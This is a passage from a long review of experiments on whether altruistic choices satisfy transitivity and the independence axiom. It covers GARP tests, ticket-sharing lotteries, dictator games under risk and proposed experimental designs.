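This result would mean little if almost any set of choices satisfied the axioms. Andreoni and Miller therefore simulated 50,000 people who chose at random from each budget. With 8 budgets, 78.1 per cent of them violated the axioms, and with 11 budgets, 94.7 per cent did. Because real people don't spread their choices evenly, Andreoni and Miller also simulated people who picked at random from the choices that students had made. Of these, 76.4 per cent violated the axioms with 8 budgets and 85.7 per cent with 11.

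The students were consistent in different ways. Andreoni and Miller sorted them into three types, placing those who were not an exact fit in the nearest one.

| Type | What the student does | Exact fit | Nearest fit | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps everything | 40 | 43 | 47.2% |
| Equalising | Gives both people the same payoff | 25 | 28.5 | 30.4% |
| Total-maximising | Gives each token to whoever gains more from it | 11 | 28.5 | 22.4% |

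The halves come from one student who was equally close to two types. The 40 perfectly selfish students cannot violate GARP, and they reveal nothing about altruists. Without them, the violation rate rises from 10 to 13 per cent, still far below the rate for random choosers.

The GARP test assumes that people prefer more money for either person, but some don't. In a further task, students in the fifth session could lower both people's payoffs together. If Ann had 10 tokens and Ben had 130, she could leave each token worth 10 cents, which gave her $1 and Ben $13, or reduce its value to as little as zero. Andreoni and Miller found that 23 per cent of subjects had jealous preferences of this kind. Such preferences may still be transitive, so violating GARP does not always mean violating transitivity.

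### Why two people's money can't reveal a longer cycle

Passing the test is weaker evidence against cycles than it seems, because each of these budgets involves only two goods, Ann's money and Ben's. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, cite a 1958 proof by Rose that with two goods and linear budgets, choices without a direct reversal are also free of longer cycles. A direct reversal is a pair of choices like Ann's, one favouring X over Y and the other Y over X. Banerjee and Murphy proved the same for GARP in 2006.

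The argument for three budgets begins with prices expressed as a share of the budget, so that each budget is worth 1. Suppose Ann's choices form a cycle in which she prefers her choice from budget 1 to her choice from budget 2, her choice from budget 2 to her choice from budget 3, and her choice from budget 3 to her choice from budget 1.

1. Let budget 1 be the one with the middle price for Ann's money. Some weighted average of the prices in budgets 2 and 3 matches that price exactly.
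2. Ben's money must then cost either no more in budget 1 than it does on that average, or more.
3. Suppose it costs no more. Ann could afford her third choice in both budget 2 and budget 3, so she could also afford it in budget 1. She passed it over there, but she preferred it to her first choice when she faced budget 3. That is a direct reversal.
4. Suppose it costs more. Ann could afford her second choice in budget 1, so it costs less than 1, or exactly 1, at the average prices too. It uses up the whole of budget 2, so she must have been able to afford it in budget 3. Her second and third choices then form a direct reversal.

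With three goods, the second step fails because matching one price leaves two others, one of which may be above the average and the other below it. Heufer's *Essays on Revealed Preference* (2009) shows that cycles can then be of any length.

The consistent students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment therefore showed only that they don't directly reverse their choices. Their choices could not have revealed a three-way cycle that contained no direct reversal. Each student also had only one recipient, so none could follow the majority of three friends, which is the kind of altruism that most simply leads to such a cycle.

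### Adding a third person

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, made the two-person test much stricter by giving 76 Berkeley students 50 budgets each, drawn as graphs on a computer screen. Twenty students were perfectly selfish, two always maximised the total and two gave both people nearly equal amounts. The others fell between these types. Most students' choices came close to satisfying GARP when treated as choices between money for themselves and money for the other person. Of the 76 students, 41 had a consistency index of at least 0.95, compared with only about one in a thousand simulated random choosers.

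The published version, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), adds budgets for three people. These were meant to separate how people trade their own money against others' from how they trade one recipient's money against another's. Because they involve three goods, they can also reveal a pure cycle. Each of 65 students divided tokens between herself and two others 50 times. An index of at least 0.95 was found for 39 students, and 16 had no violations, which rules out cycles of any length in their choices, though some of the 16 may have kept everything.

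The index doesn't distinguish direct reversals from longer cycles, so a low score is not evidence of a longer cycle. Asking people to divide a budget is also a poor way to look for cycles. Suppose Ann is splitting $12 between herself and two others, and prefers whichever split is better for two of the three. However she splits the money, she could make two people better off by taking some from the third. She therefore has no favourite split, and the one she picks reveals little about her preferences. Offering her two options at a time avoids this problem.

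### Telling a cycle from a mistake

With pairwise choices, an occasional mistake can look like a cycle. Suppose Ann prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, but picks the wrong fruit in 20 per cent of her choices. If she chooses once from each of the three pairs, her choices will form a cycle 16 per cent of the time. In general, an error rate of e gives a cycle with probability e(1 − e).

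Researchers therefore repeat each choice. A common standard, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if Ann chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, she also chooses X over Z at least half the time. Someone with a fixed transitive ranking who errs less than half the time will meet this standard.

But someone whose ranking changes may fail this test without ever having cyclic preferences. Suppose Ann buys fruit each day according to the tastes of one of her three friends, picked at random. Two of the three friends share each preference in the majority's cycle, so Ann makes each of those choices two-thirds of the time. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day.

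A different test allows for this. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If Ann only switches between transitive rankings, the three frequencies therefore can't add up to more than 2:

P(apples over bananas) + P(bananas over cherries) + P(cherries over apples) ≤ 2.

When she takes turns among her friends, the sum is exactly 2. If she follows the majority every day and slips 10 per cent of the time, it is 2.7. Researchers call this condition the triangle inequality. A 2011 psychology article by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, also called *Transitivity of preferences*, used models of changing rankings to re-examine studies designed to produce intransitive choices. Many of the data sets were compatible with transitive preferences.

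The same problem arises when researchers pool different people's choices. If a third of the subjects side with each friend, the group's choices form a cycle even though no subject has cyclic preferences. Researchers therefore need to analyze each person's choices separately.

### Choosing for a friend or a stranger

Cavagnaro, Yang and Regenwetter (2024), in *Choose for others as you would choose for yourself*, applied these methods to choices made for other people. Their 20 participants chose between lotteries for themselves, a close friend and a stranger. Lotteries with larger prizes had lower chances of winning. One, for example, offered a 7 in 24 chance of $28, and another an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. There were two sets of five lotteries, and each participant faced every pair within a set six times for each recipient, 360 choices in all. Two choices were for real money, and the friend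 or stranger received the winnings from choices made for them.

Cavagnaro and colleagues compared five accounts of each person's choices. Three assume that the person has a fixed transitive ranking and makes errors at a rate of up to 10, 25 or 50 per cent. The fourth assumes that the person moves between transitive rankings and makes no errors. The fifth allows any pattern of choices, including cycles. In the comparison, a stricter account scores higher unless the person's choices are evidence against it.

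Participants chose for themselves, for a friend and for a stranger. In each condition, the evidence supported transitivity for 18 of the 20 participants. It held in all three conditions for 17 participants and failed in all three for one. The main findings were the same when the participants repeated the experiment three weeks later. However, participants' rankings usually changed with the recipient. Of the 16 people whose rankings Cavagnaro and colleagues could compare, only three had the same ranking for all three recipients.

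Choosing for someone else therefore doesn't seem to make preferences cyclic. But the sample is small, and each lottery affected only one recipient, so the experiment could not have produced cycles that depend on weighing one person's interests against another's.

There is also evidence that some people have cyclic preferences about their own money. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate preferences from errors. People tend to decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make most of their mistakes. The researchers count a person as preferring X to Y only if, for every time limit, the person chooses X within the limit at least as often as Y, and for some limit more often. The theorem behind this test makes no assumption about the form of the person's errors.

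They applied this method to two earlier experiments on lotteries, with 60 and 30 subjects. They looked at sets of lotteries for which response times revealed every preference needed to form or rule out a cycle. On average, 19 per cent of these sets produced a cycle in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second. One subject usually chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425, and usually chose the $425 lottery over a 35 per cent chance of $450, but also chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one 60 per cent of the time. The frequencies of these three choices add up to 2.15.

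Subjects favoured the better chance when the options were a small step apart and the bigger prize when they were a large step apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues often find this pattern, which resembles the series of lives that runs from agony to a hangnail. Their figures are not conclusive, because the theorem concerns the true frequencies of a person's choices and the experiments observed only a limited number of choices. In the second experiment, each subject faced each pair 20 times, so chance could account for some of the apparent cycles. Still, if cycles occur when only Ann's money is at stake, a cycle in her giving might have nothing to do with altruism.

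### When the set-up changes the gift

Experimenters can also mistake a change in the situation for an inconsistency. Suppose Ann has $10, Ben has nothing, and she gives him $5. If the experimenter moves $1 from Ann to Ben before she decides, she should give $4, since she can still leave them with $5 each. In practice, people reduce their gifts by less than the amount moved. When Gary Bolton and Elena Katok moved $3 to the recipient in a dictator game, the average gift fell by only 86 cents.

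Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, tested two explanations of such choices. They gave 119 dictators 18 decisions each, varying the price of giving and the recipient's starting money. Only 40 per cent made choices that fit a utility function over the two final payoffs. When the function could also depend on the amount given, the figure rose to 66 per cent. A function with more inputs will always fit at least as many people, so the extra flexibility may explain some of the increase. But the increase also makes sense if people value the act of giving as well as its result.

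Dictator games that also allow taking show a larger effect of the menu. In 2007 the economist John List reported that dictators were less likely to give anything when they could also take money from the recipient. Suppose Ann gives Ben $1 when she can only give. When she can also take $5 from him, she neither gives nor takes, perhaps because this now seems decent enough. If an outcome is only what each person gets, she has reversed her preference between giving $1 and giving nothing, since she could do either both times. But List compared different groups of people, so his results don't show that any one person did this. As with Sen's dinner guest, Ann could also have a transitive ranking on each menu.

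A test of transitivity should therefore keep everything except the options the same. Offering choices in pairs is not enough if one pair presents an allocation as a gift and another presents it as money left untaken.

### A test designed to find a cycle

None of these experiments directly tests for a preference cycle that altruism predicts. An experiment could do this by letting Ann choose how to divide $18 among three strangers, with none for herself.

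| | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | $9 | $6 | $3 |
| Split 2 | $3 | $9 | $6 |
| Split 3 | $6 | $3 | $9 |

Two of the three people do better under split 2 than split 1, two do better under split 3 than split 2, and two do better under split 1 than split 3. If Ann always prefers the split that is better for the majority, her preferences form a cycle. The three splits have the same total, the same lowest payoff and the same gaps between payoffs, so if she cares only about these features, she will be indifferent between the splits.

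An experiment could distinguish preference from indifference by starting each trial with one split in place and letting Ann pay 20 cents of her own money to replace it with another. She should face every pair in both directions many times, in random order. If she likes having more money and pays to move from split 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, her strict preferences form a cycle.

The recipients should be new for each trial. Otherwise, Ann might favour Alan once and Betty the next time to be fair overall. New recipients are needed even if the experimenter carries out only one trial, picked at random, because Ann's decisions then form a lottery over the splits. If she cares about equal chances, she may vary her choices to even out the odds. Her choices would then appear to violate transitivity when they actually violate independence.

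A matched condition would replace the three people with three equally likely colours. Under split 1, Ann herself would get $9 on red, $6 on blue and $3 on green, and the other splits would rearrange the same amounts. All three splits are then the same lottery in the VNM framework, so she has no reason to pay to switch. If she still pays to switch from one split to the next until she is back where she started, her concern for people does not explain it, and she is probably counting how often one option beats another, as with Temkin's dice. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, made a similar comparison with children aged 5 to 11, who chose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries and pairs of ways to share.

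Ann should also repeat the test some weeks later. Nitsch et al. (2022) doubt that current measures of rationality reliably capture differences between individuals, so cyclic choices in one session would not show that she has a lasting preference.

The evidence for an altruistic cycle would be strong if the same people paid for each of the three predicted changes in most trials, with the three frequencies adding up to clearly more than 2, and rarely paid for the reverse changes. They would also have to do this in both sessions, and much less often with colours than with people.

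Several results would count against the cycle that comes from following the majority. If Ann refused to pay, that would suggest she doesn't care which split the strangers get. If she paid about equally often in both directions, that would suggest noise. Frequencies adding up to 2 or less would fit someone who moves between transitive rankings. If circular choices were just as common with colours, that would suggest they come from the way she compares options. None of these results would count against the cycle from agony to a hangnail. Testing that cycle would take a longer series, in which each step replaces a loss with a slightly smaller one for many more people.

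## What experiments on sharing chances show about independence

Most experiments on giving involve sums that are certain to arrive, so they can test transitivity but not independence, which is a condition on lotteries. To test independence, economists have let people divide the chances of winning a prize instead of the prize itself. Suppose Ann splits the chances of a single prize between Alan and Betty, and has no stake in it herself. If Alan's chance is p, expected utility theory values the lottery at

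p × u(Alan wins) + (1 − p) × u(Betty wins).

This is linear in p, so Ann, like the mother with the treat, can't strictly prefer an even split to both extremes without violating independence. But choosing an even split is only weak evidence of a violation, because she may be indifferent among all the splits.

### Twenty tickets and two families

Andreoni and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, one of two poor Kenyan households, A and B, would win $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 lottery tickets, for example eight to A and two to B, and the participant divided the other ten between the households. A random draw of one ticket then decided the winner.

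The experimenters tried to make the households equally deserving. Participants saw photographs of 16 similar families and knew that two of them were A and B, but not which two. Each participant received a flat $15 and had nothing to gain from the result. No household appeared in more than one of a participant's tasks, and the experimenters carried out only one of each participant's tasks.

When the computer has split its tickets 8–2, a participant can be fair in two ways. She can give A two tickets and B eight, so that each household holds ten of the 20. Andreoni and colleagues call this the ex ante fair choice. Or she can give each household five, so that both have an equal chance if the winning ticket is one of hers. They call this the ex post fair choice.

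Participants who divided their tickets before the draw mostly evened out the totals. Others divided theirs after learning that one of their own tickets had won, but not which one, and most often chose five each. In this second group, ex ante fair choices were 34 percentage points less common than in the first, and ex post fair choices were 35 points more common. Participants who did both kinds of task switched between the two standards as the task changed.

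### Dividing the same tickets twice

In one treatment, the experimenters also let participants revise their choices. The 71 participants completed four ordinary ex ante tasks and then four more. The experimenters then returned to the last four without warning and told each participant whether one of her own tickets had won. If one had, she could confirm or change her division. Participants changed 68.3 per cent of these choices, and 71.1 per cent of the changes were to an equal split of five each.

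Surprise doesn't seem to explain the revisions. In three other treatments, participants had already made some choices after learning that one of their tickets had won, and they still revised 53 to 70 per cent of their later choices. Across all four treatments, participants switched from the ex ante fair division to the ex post fair one in 44.3 per cent of the pairs of original and final choices. Someone who picked at random from the 11 possible divisions each time would do so in less than 1 per cent of pairs. The next most common pattern, at 17.2 per cent, was to choose the ex ante fair division and keep it.

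Revising undoes the equality that the first choice created. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A, and the participant gives all ten of hers to B. Each household has a 50 per cent chance. If she plans to split her tickets evenly whenever one of them wins, A wins in two ways:

- One of the computer's tickets wins, which has a probability of 50 per cent.
- One of the participant's tickets wins and A holds it after the new split, which has a probability of 50 per cent × 50 per cent = 25 per cent.

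A's chance before the draw is therefore 75 per cent. If the computer instead splits 8–2, the same habit raises A's chance from 50 to 65 per cent.

The revisions also bear on independence. The full lottery is a half-and-half mixture of the computer's ten tickets and the participant's ten. The computer's half is the same whatever she does, so under independence it shouldn't affect how she ranks divisions of her own half. Yet a participant who revises picks 2–8 over 5–5 while the computer's tickets are in play, and 5–5 over 2–8 once they are out of play. If both preferences are strict and she judges the remaining tickets afresh, she violates independence. Participants who kept the ex ante fair division also violate it if they strictly preferred that division to giving all their tickets to either household. Under independence, the value of a division is linear in the number of tickets a household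 gets, so a split can't be better than both extremes.

### Paying people to abandon an even split

To test whether the preferences were strict, Andreoni and colleagues offered to raise the prize if participants gave all ten of their tickets to the household they had favoured less. Someone who had answered the computer's 8–2 with 2–8 could raise the prize from $10 to $10.10 by giving all ten to A. If she had no preference between the households, any increase should have persuaded her. The winning household received the extra money, so she had no selfish reason to accept or refuse.

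Participants refused the extra 10 cents in 75 per cent of these tasks and an extra $5 in 47 per cent. In the example, refusing $5 means choosing a balanced lottery for $10 over one for $15 that A wins with a probability of 90 per cent, which considerably reduces the households' expected money.

Participants also preferred their revised divisions, rather than choosing them only to break ties. In 67 per cent of tasks where participants had revised, they refused an extra 10 cents to give all their tickets to one household. In a third treatment, which offered 10 cents for returning to the original division, they refused in 56 per cent.

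A refusal is weaker evidence when the computer gives all its tickets to A. The ex ante fair choice is then to give all ten to B, but someone who just wanted B to win would do the same. The photographs gave participants little reason to prefer B, and the problem doesn't arise when the fair choice gives tickets to both households.

### Commitments and plans

Someone who wants the overall chances to be equal, and who sees that she will upset them later, has a reason to give up the option to revise, whereas someone who wants to treat the households equally at each stage has a reason to keep it. In a further treatment, 72 participants made four choices with revisions and then four in which they could say in advance whether they wanted to be able to revise. They chose to give up the option 40.6 per cent of the time and to keep it 30.2 per cent of the time, and were indifferent 29.2 per cent of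 the time.

These totals suggest that many people regretted their revisions, but the people who revised most were not the ones who asked for commitment.

| Behaviour in the first four rounds | Later chose flexibility | Later chose commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Revised twice, each time from ex ante fair to ex post fair | More than 50% | 17% |
| Never revised | 12% | More than 65% |

Participants who kept the option to revise used it for 85.4 per cent of their choices. Andreoni and colleagues infer that many of those who committed only wanted to avoid answering the same question twice. The groups are small, but the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance. Offering commitment reduced the share of pairs that moved from ex ante fair to ex post fair, from 36.8 to 17.4 per cent, and increased the share that stayed ex ante fair, from 16.7 to 35.4 per cent. A minority of participants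 may therefore have wanted to prevent themselves from changing their choices later.

The experimenters also asked 46 participants to write their revisions in advance. After dividing the tickets, but before learning anything new, each participant said how she wanted to divide them if one of her own tickets won. Of these plans, 57 per cent gave each household five tickets and only 16 per cent kept the totals equal. The final choices of people who revised after the draw were almost the same, at 53 and 15 per cent.

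Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of equalising claims when luck has given equally deserving people unequal ones. Participants apply this rule to all 20 tickets before the draw, and to their own ten when they consider what to do if one of those has won. Nearly everyone who switched from the ex ante to the ex post fair division explained in a questionnaire that they were equalising the chances both times, and no participant mentioned a conflict. The researchers leave open whether people overlook the conflict or see it and don't think it matters.

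The written plans complicate the case against independence. A plan to split the tickets 5–5 if one of them wins produces the same final probabilities as splitting them 5–5 at the start. Many participants therefore chose 2–8 under one description and 5–5 under another, although the VNM framework treats both descriptions as the same set of lotteries. No fixed ranking of lotteries fits both choices, whether or not it satisfies independence. Saito's formula and the other models that give up the axiom all assume such a ranking, so they don't describe these participants either.

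### Fairness or distorted probabilities

A preference for an even split of tickets could also come from the way people weigh probabilities. Suppose Ann has no special concern for equal chances but treats each probability as if it were its square root. Her scores then match those of the mother who added the square roots of her children's chances, so she divides the tickets evenly. Andreoni and colleagues point out that tasks with tickets can hardly distinguish this explanation from a concern for how well each household can expect to do.

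The experimenters therefore ran a version in which participants split money. They fixed one division of a prize between two recipients, the participant chose another, and a coin toss decided which one was carried out. Suppose the fixed division gives everything to A. Ann's distorted weight on her own division doesn't depend on how she divides the money, so she should choose the division she likes best, such as an equal one. If she cares about the recipients' expected payoffs, she should give more to B to make up for the chance that A gets everything.

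This version produced broadly the same reversals, and the results suggest that the population may include both kinds of people. Participants were also less likely to misunderstand the lottery, because they didn't have to combine two stages of ticket draws. Still, some of the violations in the ticket tasks may have nothing to do with fairness.

### When the dictator could win the prize herself

Ann's choice is harder if the chances she gives away are her own. Expected utility then predicts that she will keep all of them, unless she would rather the other person won. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, tested this with an adapted dictator game in Amsterdam. Le Lec (2019), in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*, reprints the full paper. Of the 128 participants, some were dictators and the others were passive recipients.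 Each dictator divided ten tokens with a new recipient in every round, under three sets of rules:

- **Sure money:** each token was worth a tenth of its holder's prize.
- **One winner:** each token gave its holder a 10 per cent chance of the prize, and exactly one of the two people won.
- **Separate draws:** each token gave the same 10 per cent chance, but the two people's draws were independent, so both could win or neither.

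The rules with one winner are the ones that test independence. With equal prizes of €20, the only possible results are (20, 0) and (0, 20). Under independence, a dictator who prefers the first should keep all ten tokens, however much she dislikes inequality, because both results are equally unequal and passing tokens only makes the second more likely.

With separate draws, giving can be consistent with the axiom. Take Fehr and Schmidt's function with α = 1 and β = 0.6, the values for a person who strongly dislikes being behind and also dislikes being ahead. Winning alone scores 8, both winning scores 20, losing alone scores −20 and both losing scores 0. If the dictator keeps everything, her expected utility is 8. If she passes one token, it is

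0.81 × 8 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 0 = 8.08.

She gives up some of her own chance so that they might both win. If there were only one winner, passing a token would lower her expected utility from 8 to 5.2.

The median gift was zero under every combination of rules and prizes, and the average gift was 1.13 tokens. Krawczyk and Le Lec looked separately at the 35 people who gave at least one token when the money was certain. When both prizes were €20, these people gave an average of 2.43 tokens of sure money, 1.98 with separate draws and 1.34 with one winner. They gave less when equal results were impossible, which suggests they cared about ex post fairness. That concern alone can't explain why they still gave something. The pattern was less clear when the two prizes differed.

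Indifference is unlikely to explain these gifts. The experimenters didn't offer payments to test for it, but few people are exactly indifferent between winning €20 and seeing a stranger win it. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the gifts either, since dictators who gave made no more mistakes on the comprehension questions than those who didn't.

The reprinted paper also describes a three-person game by Edi Karni, Tim Salmon and Barry Sopher (2008) that removes some of the dictator's personal interest. The dictator can give up a little of her own expected payoff to make the procedure fairer between two other people. This is closer to the mother's situation than a game in which the dictator shares her own chances.

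### Five gifts with the same expected value

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, varied the risk while holding expected payoffs constant. Their 152 participants at the University of Maryland formed pairs, and each dictator divided 100 tokens worth 10 cents each. If she passed x tokens, the payoffs in five of the tasks were:

| Task | Dictator | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sure money | 100 − x | x |
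| Risk for the recipient, large prize | 100 − x | x% chance of 100 |
| Risk for the recipient, small prize | 100 − x | 2x% chance of 50, with x at most 50 |
| One winner | (100 − x)% chance of 100 | Wins the 100 if the dictator doesn't |
| Separate draws | (100 − x)% chance of 100 | x% chance of 100, drawn separately |

In every row, the dictator's expected payoff is 100 − x tokens and the recipient's is x. Someone who cares only about expected payoffs should therefore give the same amount in all five tasks, at least for x up to 50.

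When only one player could win, 43 per cent of the dictators shared their chances. The average gift across all dictators was 18 tokens, not significantly less than the 21 they gave when the money was certain. Even divisions were about as common, at 16 per cent with one winner and 22 per cent with certain money. Like the Amsterdam results, these gifts are hard to reconcile with independence, and no theory based only on final payoffs can explain them if the dictator prefers to win herself.

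A purely ex ante theory fails too, according to Brock and colleagues, because dictators gave less when only the recipient faced risk. But a purely ex post theory can't explain how giving differed between the two tasks in which only the recipient faced risk. The dictators who gave something gave more when the recipient's possible prize was large than when it was small. A dictator who dislikes being behind should do the opposite, because the large prize may put the recipient ahead of her, while the small one can't if she keeps at least half.

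A sixth task let dictators change the spread of both people's payoffs but not the averages. At the middle setting, each person had an even chance of 25 or 75 tokens. Dictators who gave more money when payoffs were certain tended to choose settings closer to the middle. The link between giving money and equalising chances also held in the other tasks when the researchers left out people who never gave anything.

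The two experiments agree that people share chances when only one person can win, but they disagree about how much the rules matter.

| Giving with one winner | Krawczyk and Le Lec | Brock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with separate draws | Lower | Similar |
| Compared with sure money | Lower | No significant difference |

The Amsterdam results therefore give more weight to ex post fairness. A comment on the Maryland experiment, also titled *Dictating the Risk* (2016), argues that the experiment barely supports the case against a purely ex ante theory, because results in the most relevant tasks didn't differ significantly and the case assumes that dictators are neutral towards risk. If Ann thinks that Ben dislikes risk, she may regard a 20 per cent chance of $10 as worth less to him than $2. She could then give different amounts in the two cases while comparing only people's prospects.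 The comment also objects that the tasks differed in how much they revealed about the dictator's choice, and that people may use risk as an excuse to give less.

These objections concern what kind of fairness people care about, and they don't restore independence, because a purely ex ante theory also violates the axiom. Besides the taste for ex ante fairness mentioned earlier, Feldman and López Vargas find that concern about ex post inequality changed most of their participants' attitude to risk.

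Having a stake may also affect how often people revise their choices. Andreoni and colleagues discuss a 2016 experiment by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen in which each player had a selfish interest in the result. Players did not often revise their choices after the draw. But they might have been returning favours, telling themselves self-serving stories or changing their minds about what other players would do, so we can't tell from the experiment how they judged fairness.

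### Randomising for other reasons

A more recent experiment raises doubts about how much of this behaviour comes from a concern for equal chances. In 2025 Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu let 104 dictators put weights on different ways to divide $10, which set the probability of each division. Hashidate and Yoshihara report that only 17 per cent of the dictators chose a single division for certain in all four problems. Saito's model fitted only 27 per cent. It predicts a sure choice or a mixture of at most two divisions, whereas participants spread their weights widely.

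Adding another division to the menu also led 42 per cent of participants to put a higher probability on one that was already there, which is difficult to explain by the chances they gave the recipient. Hashidate and Yoshihara suggest that people randomise to avoid committing to a selfish choice when a more generous one is available. In their example, a dictator who can choose (10, 0) or (5, 5) keeps everything with probability 0.715 and splits equally with probability 0.285. When she can also give everything away, the probability of an equal split rises to 0.322 and that of keeping everything falls to 0.483.

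Ex ante fairness is a property of the lottery Ann chooses, while this discomfort depends on what else she could have chosen. The two explanations make different predictions. Hashidate and Yoshihara say that a concern for ex ante fairness can make people more likely to choose the most selfish division when the menu grows, which their own model rules out. They list Miao and Zhong (2018) among the works that explain randomising by ex ante fairness.

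People also randomise when generosity isn't involved. Hashidate and Yoshihara mention experimental evidence from Agranov and Ortoleva, and a field study of applicants to German universities who randomised over the schools they ranked. If people like to hedge between options of any kind, dividing chances between two people may be the same habit. An experiment on altruism therefore needs to measure how often the same people break independence when only their own money is at stake.

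### The baseline with one's own money

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, provide one such measure. Their 308 participants in Britain and Germany chose repeatedly between lotteries for themselves, in pounds or euros. One pair of choices tests independence:

| | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 30% chance of 10, 45% chance of 20 | 40% chance of 9, 35% chance of 24 |
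| Same choice with the chances halved | 15% chance of 10, 22.5% chance of 20 | 20% chance of 9, 17.5% chance of 24 |

In each lottery, the remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing. Each lottery in the second row gives a 50% chance of playing the corresponding lottery in the first row and a 50% chance of winning nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers the first lottery in one row should also prefer the first lottery in the other.

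In the first round, 32 per cent of participants violated this condition. By the fifth round, after seeing the same choices repeatedly without learning any results, 25 per cent did. The decline could be due to chance, though participants became clearly more consistent in most other respects. When Dohmen and Gerasimou combined all five rounds and treated changes of mind as possible signs of indifference, the figure was 37 per cent.

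These rates probably overstate how many people reject independence. Participants could pay a small fee to put off a choice, and someone who chose from one pair but put off the other counted as a violator. They put off the halved choice 192 times and the original one 59 times, perhaps because the halved probabilities were awkward to compare. Mistakes can also produce apparent violations. If everyone's preferences satisfied independence but they picked the wrong lottery 15 per cent of the time, their two choices would disagree in about 25 per cent of cases (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). Such mistakes are likely here because the lotteries in each pair have the same average payoff.

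The baseline can't simply be subtracted from the 44.3 per cent in the ticket experiment, because one task offered two options and the other 11. But it shows how easily an experimenter who gave people just one pair of choices could mistake ordinary errors for moral convictions.

### The same choice with and without a coin

A cleaner test would use the same two allocations throughout and change only the third outcome that both are mixed with. Suppose Ann can give Alan $9 and Betty $5, or Alan $5 and Betty $9. One option also pays her 20 cents, and the experimenter varies which. Sometimes the allocation she picks is certain. At other times it takes effect only if a coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads, the outcome is the same whichever option she picked. She also gets the 20 cents only on tails, so the coin mixes both options with the same outcome.

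If Ann has no favourite between the two strangers and wants a little more money, her choices should look like this:

| Result of heads | If she satisfies independence | If she wants equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | Takes the 20 cents | Takes the 20 cents |
| Alan gets $20, Betty nothing | Takes the 20 cents | Gives Betty the $9, even without the 20 cents |
| Alan gets nothing, Betty $20 | Takes the 20 cents | Gives Alan the $9, even without the 20 cents |
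| Both get $10 | Takes the 20 cents | Takes the 20 cents |

The payments distinguish indifference from strict preference. In the first row, Ann always chooses the option that comes with the payment, which shows that she doesn't mind who gets the $9. In the second and third rows, she gives up the payment, which shows a strict preference. The last row tests whether the coin itself affects her choices. Heads treats both strangers alike in that row, so if her choices change there too, something other than unequal chances is responsible. Distorted probabilities can't produce the pattern in the middle rows, because tails has the same probability under both options.

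The experimenter should present each lottery in two ways, once in a table showing the results for both heads and tails, and once by asking Ann what to do if the coin lands tails. The written plans in the ticket experiment suggest that many people will compensate the unlucky stranger when they see the table but ignore the heads result when asked only about tails. This pattern in Ann's choices would show that her preferences depend on the description of the lottery. If she compensates the stranger both times, the evidence against independence is much stronger.

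In the own-money condition, two accounts, blue and green, would replace Alan and Betty, and a second fair coin would decide which account Ann receives. Putting $9 in blue and $5 in green then gives her the same lottery as putting $5 in blue and $9 in green, regardless of what happens if the first coin lands heads, so she has no reason to give up 20 cents to balance the accounts. She would also face the pair of choices from Dohmen and Gerasimou, without the option to defer them, to measure how often she breaks independence in ordinary gambles. Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020) matched conditions in a similar way in *Sharing or gambling?*, comparing risky choices in a social setting with otherwise identical individual choices. People took relatively more risk in the unfavourable social position than when deciding alone, but little or no more in the favourable one.

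As in the test for cycles, each trial should use new strangers, so that paying for one trial at random doesn't link their chances across trials. In the Maryland experiment, each dictator had the same recipient for all six tasks, so the recipient's chances may have been linked in this way. Researchers could check whether the random payment affects choices by having a separate group make only one choice each.

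Ann should face every combination several times, so that the experimenter can compare opposite changes. Mistakes would lead her to favour the stranger who does better on heads about as often as the one who does worse. A concern for equal chances would lead her to consistently favour the one who does worse, and to give up 20 cents to do so. If she did this for strangers but not for the blue and green accounts, and rarely broke independence in her own gambles, neither carelessness nor a general taste for hedging could easily explain it. If she paid just as readily to balance the accounts, she would probably be following a habit of evening things out, and her choices for Alan and Betty would be weak evidence about altruism.

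## Whether the violations are mistakes, excuses or considered preferences

Even a clear violation of the axioms in an experiment doesn't show why people chose as they did. A defender of independence could accept all the results on sharing chances and still deny that they are evidence about what a rational altruist should want. Ann may have been looking for an excuse to keep her money, or she may have misread the numbers. Either way, her preferences could satisfy all four axioms even though her choices don't.

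### Risk as a reason not to give

Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people use risk as an excuse. For each of 100 Stanford students, she first looked for the donation to the American Red Cross that the student liked as much as receiving $10. Suppose this is $16 for Ann, the median in the main sample. Ann then values a 95 per cent chance of $10 for herself and a 95 per cent chance of $16 for the Red Cross. Since she is indifferent between the two prizes, independence requires her to be indifferent between the two lotteries. Both should be worth the same sure sum of her own money and the same sure donation.

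Forty-two students wouldn't give up $10 even for a $30 donation, and one gave inconsistent answers, so the main results cover the other 57. When a lottery and the sure amount went to the same recipient, these students treated risk to the charity's money almost exactly as they treated risk to their own. When they chose between money for themselves and money for the charity, the value they put on lotteries, as a share of the value of a sure prize, was about 10 percentage points lower for the charity's lotteries and about 5 points higher for their own. A 5 per cent chance that the charity would get nothing cut the donation's value by 32 per cent when the alternative was money for the student, but by only 8 per cent when the alternative was a sure donation.

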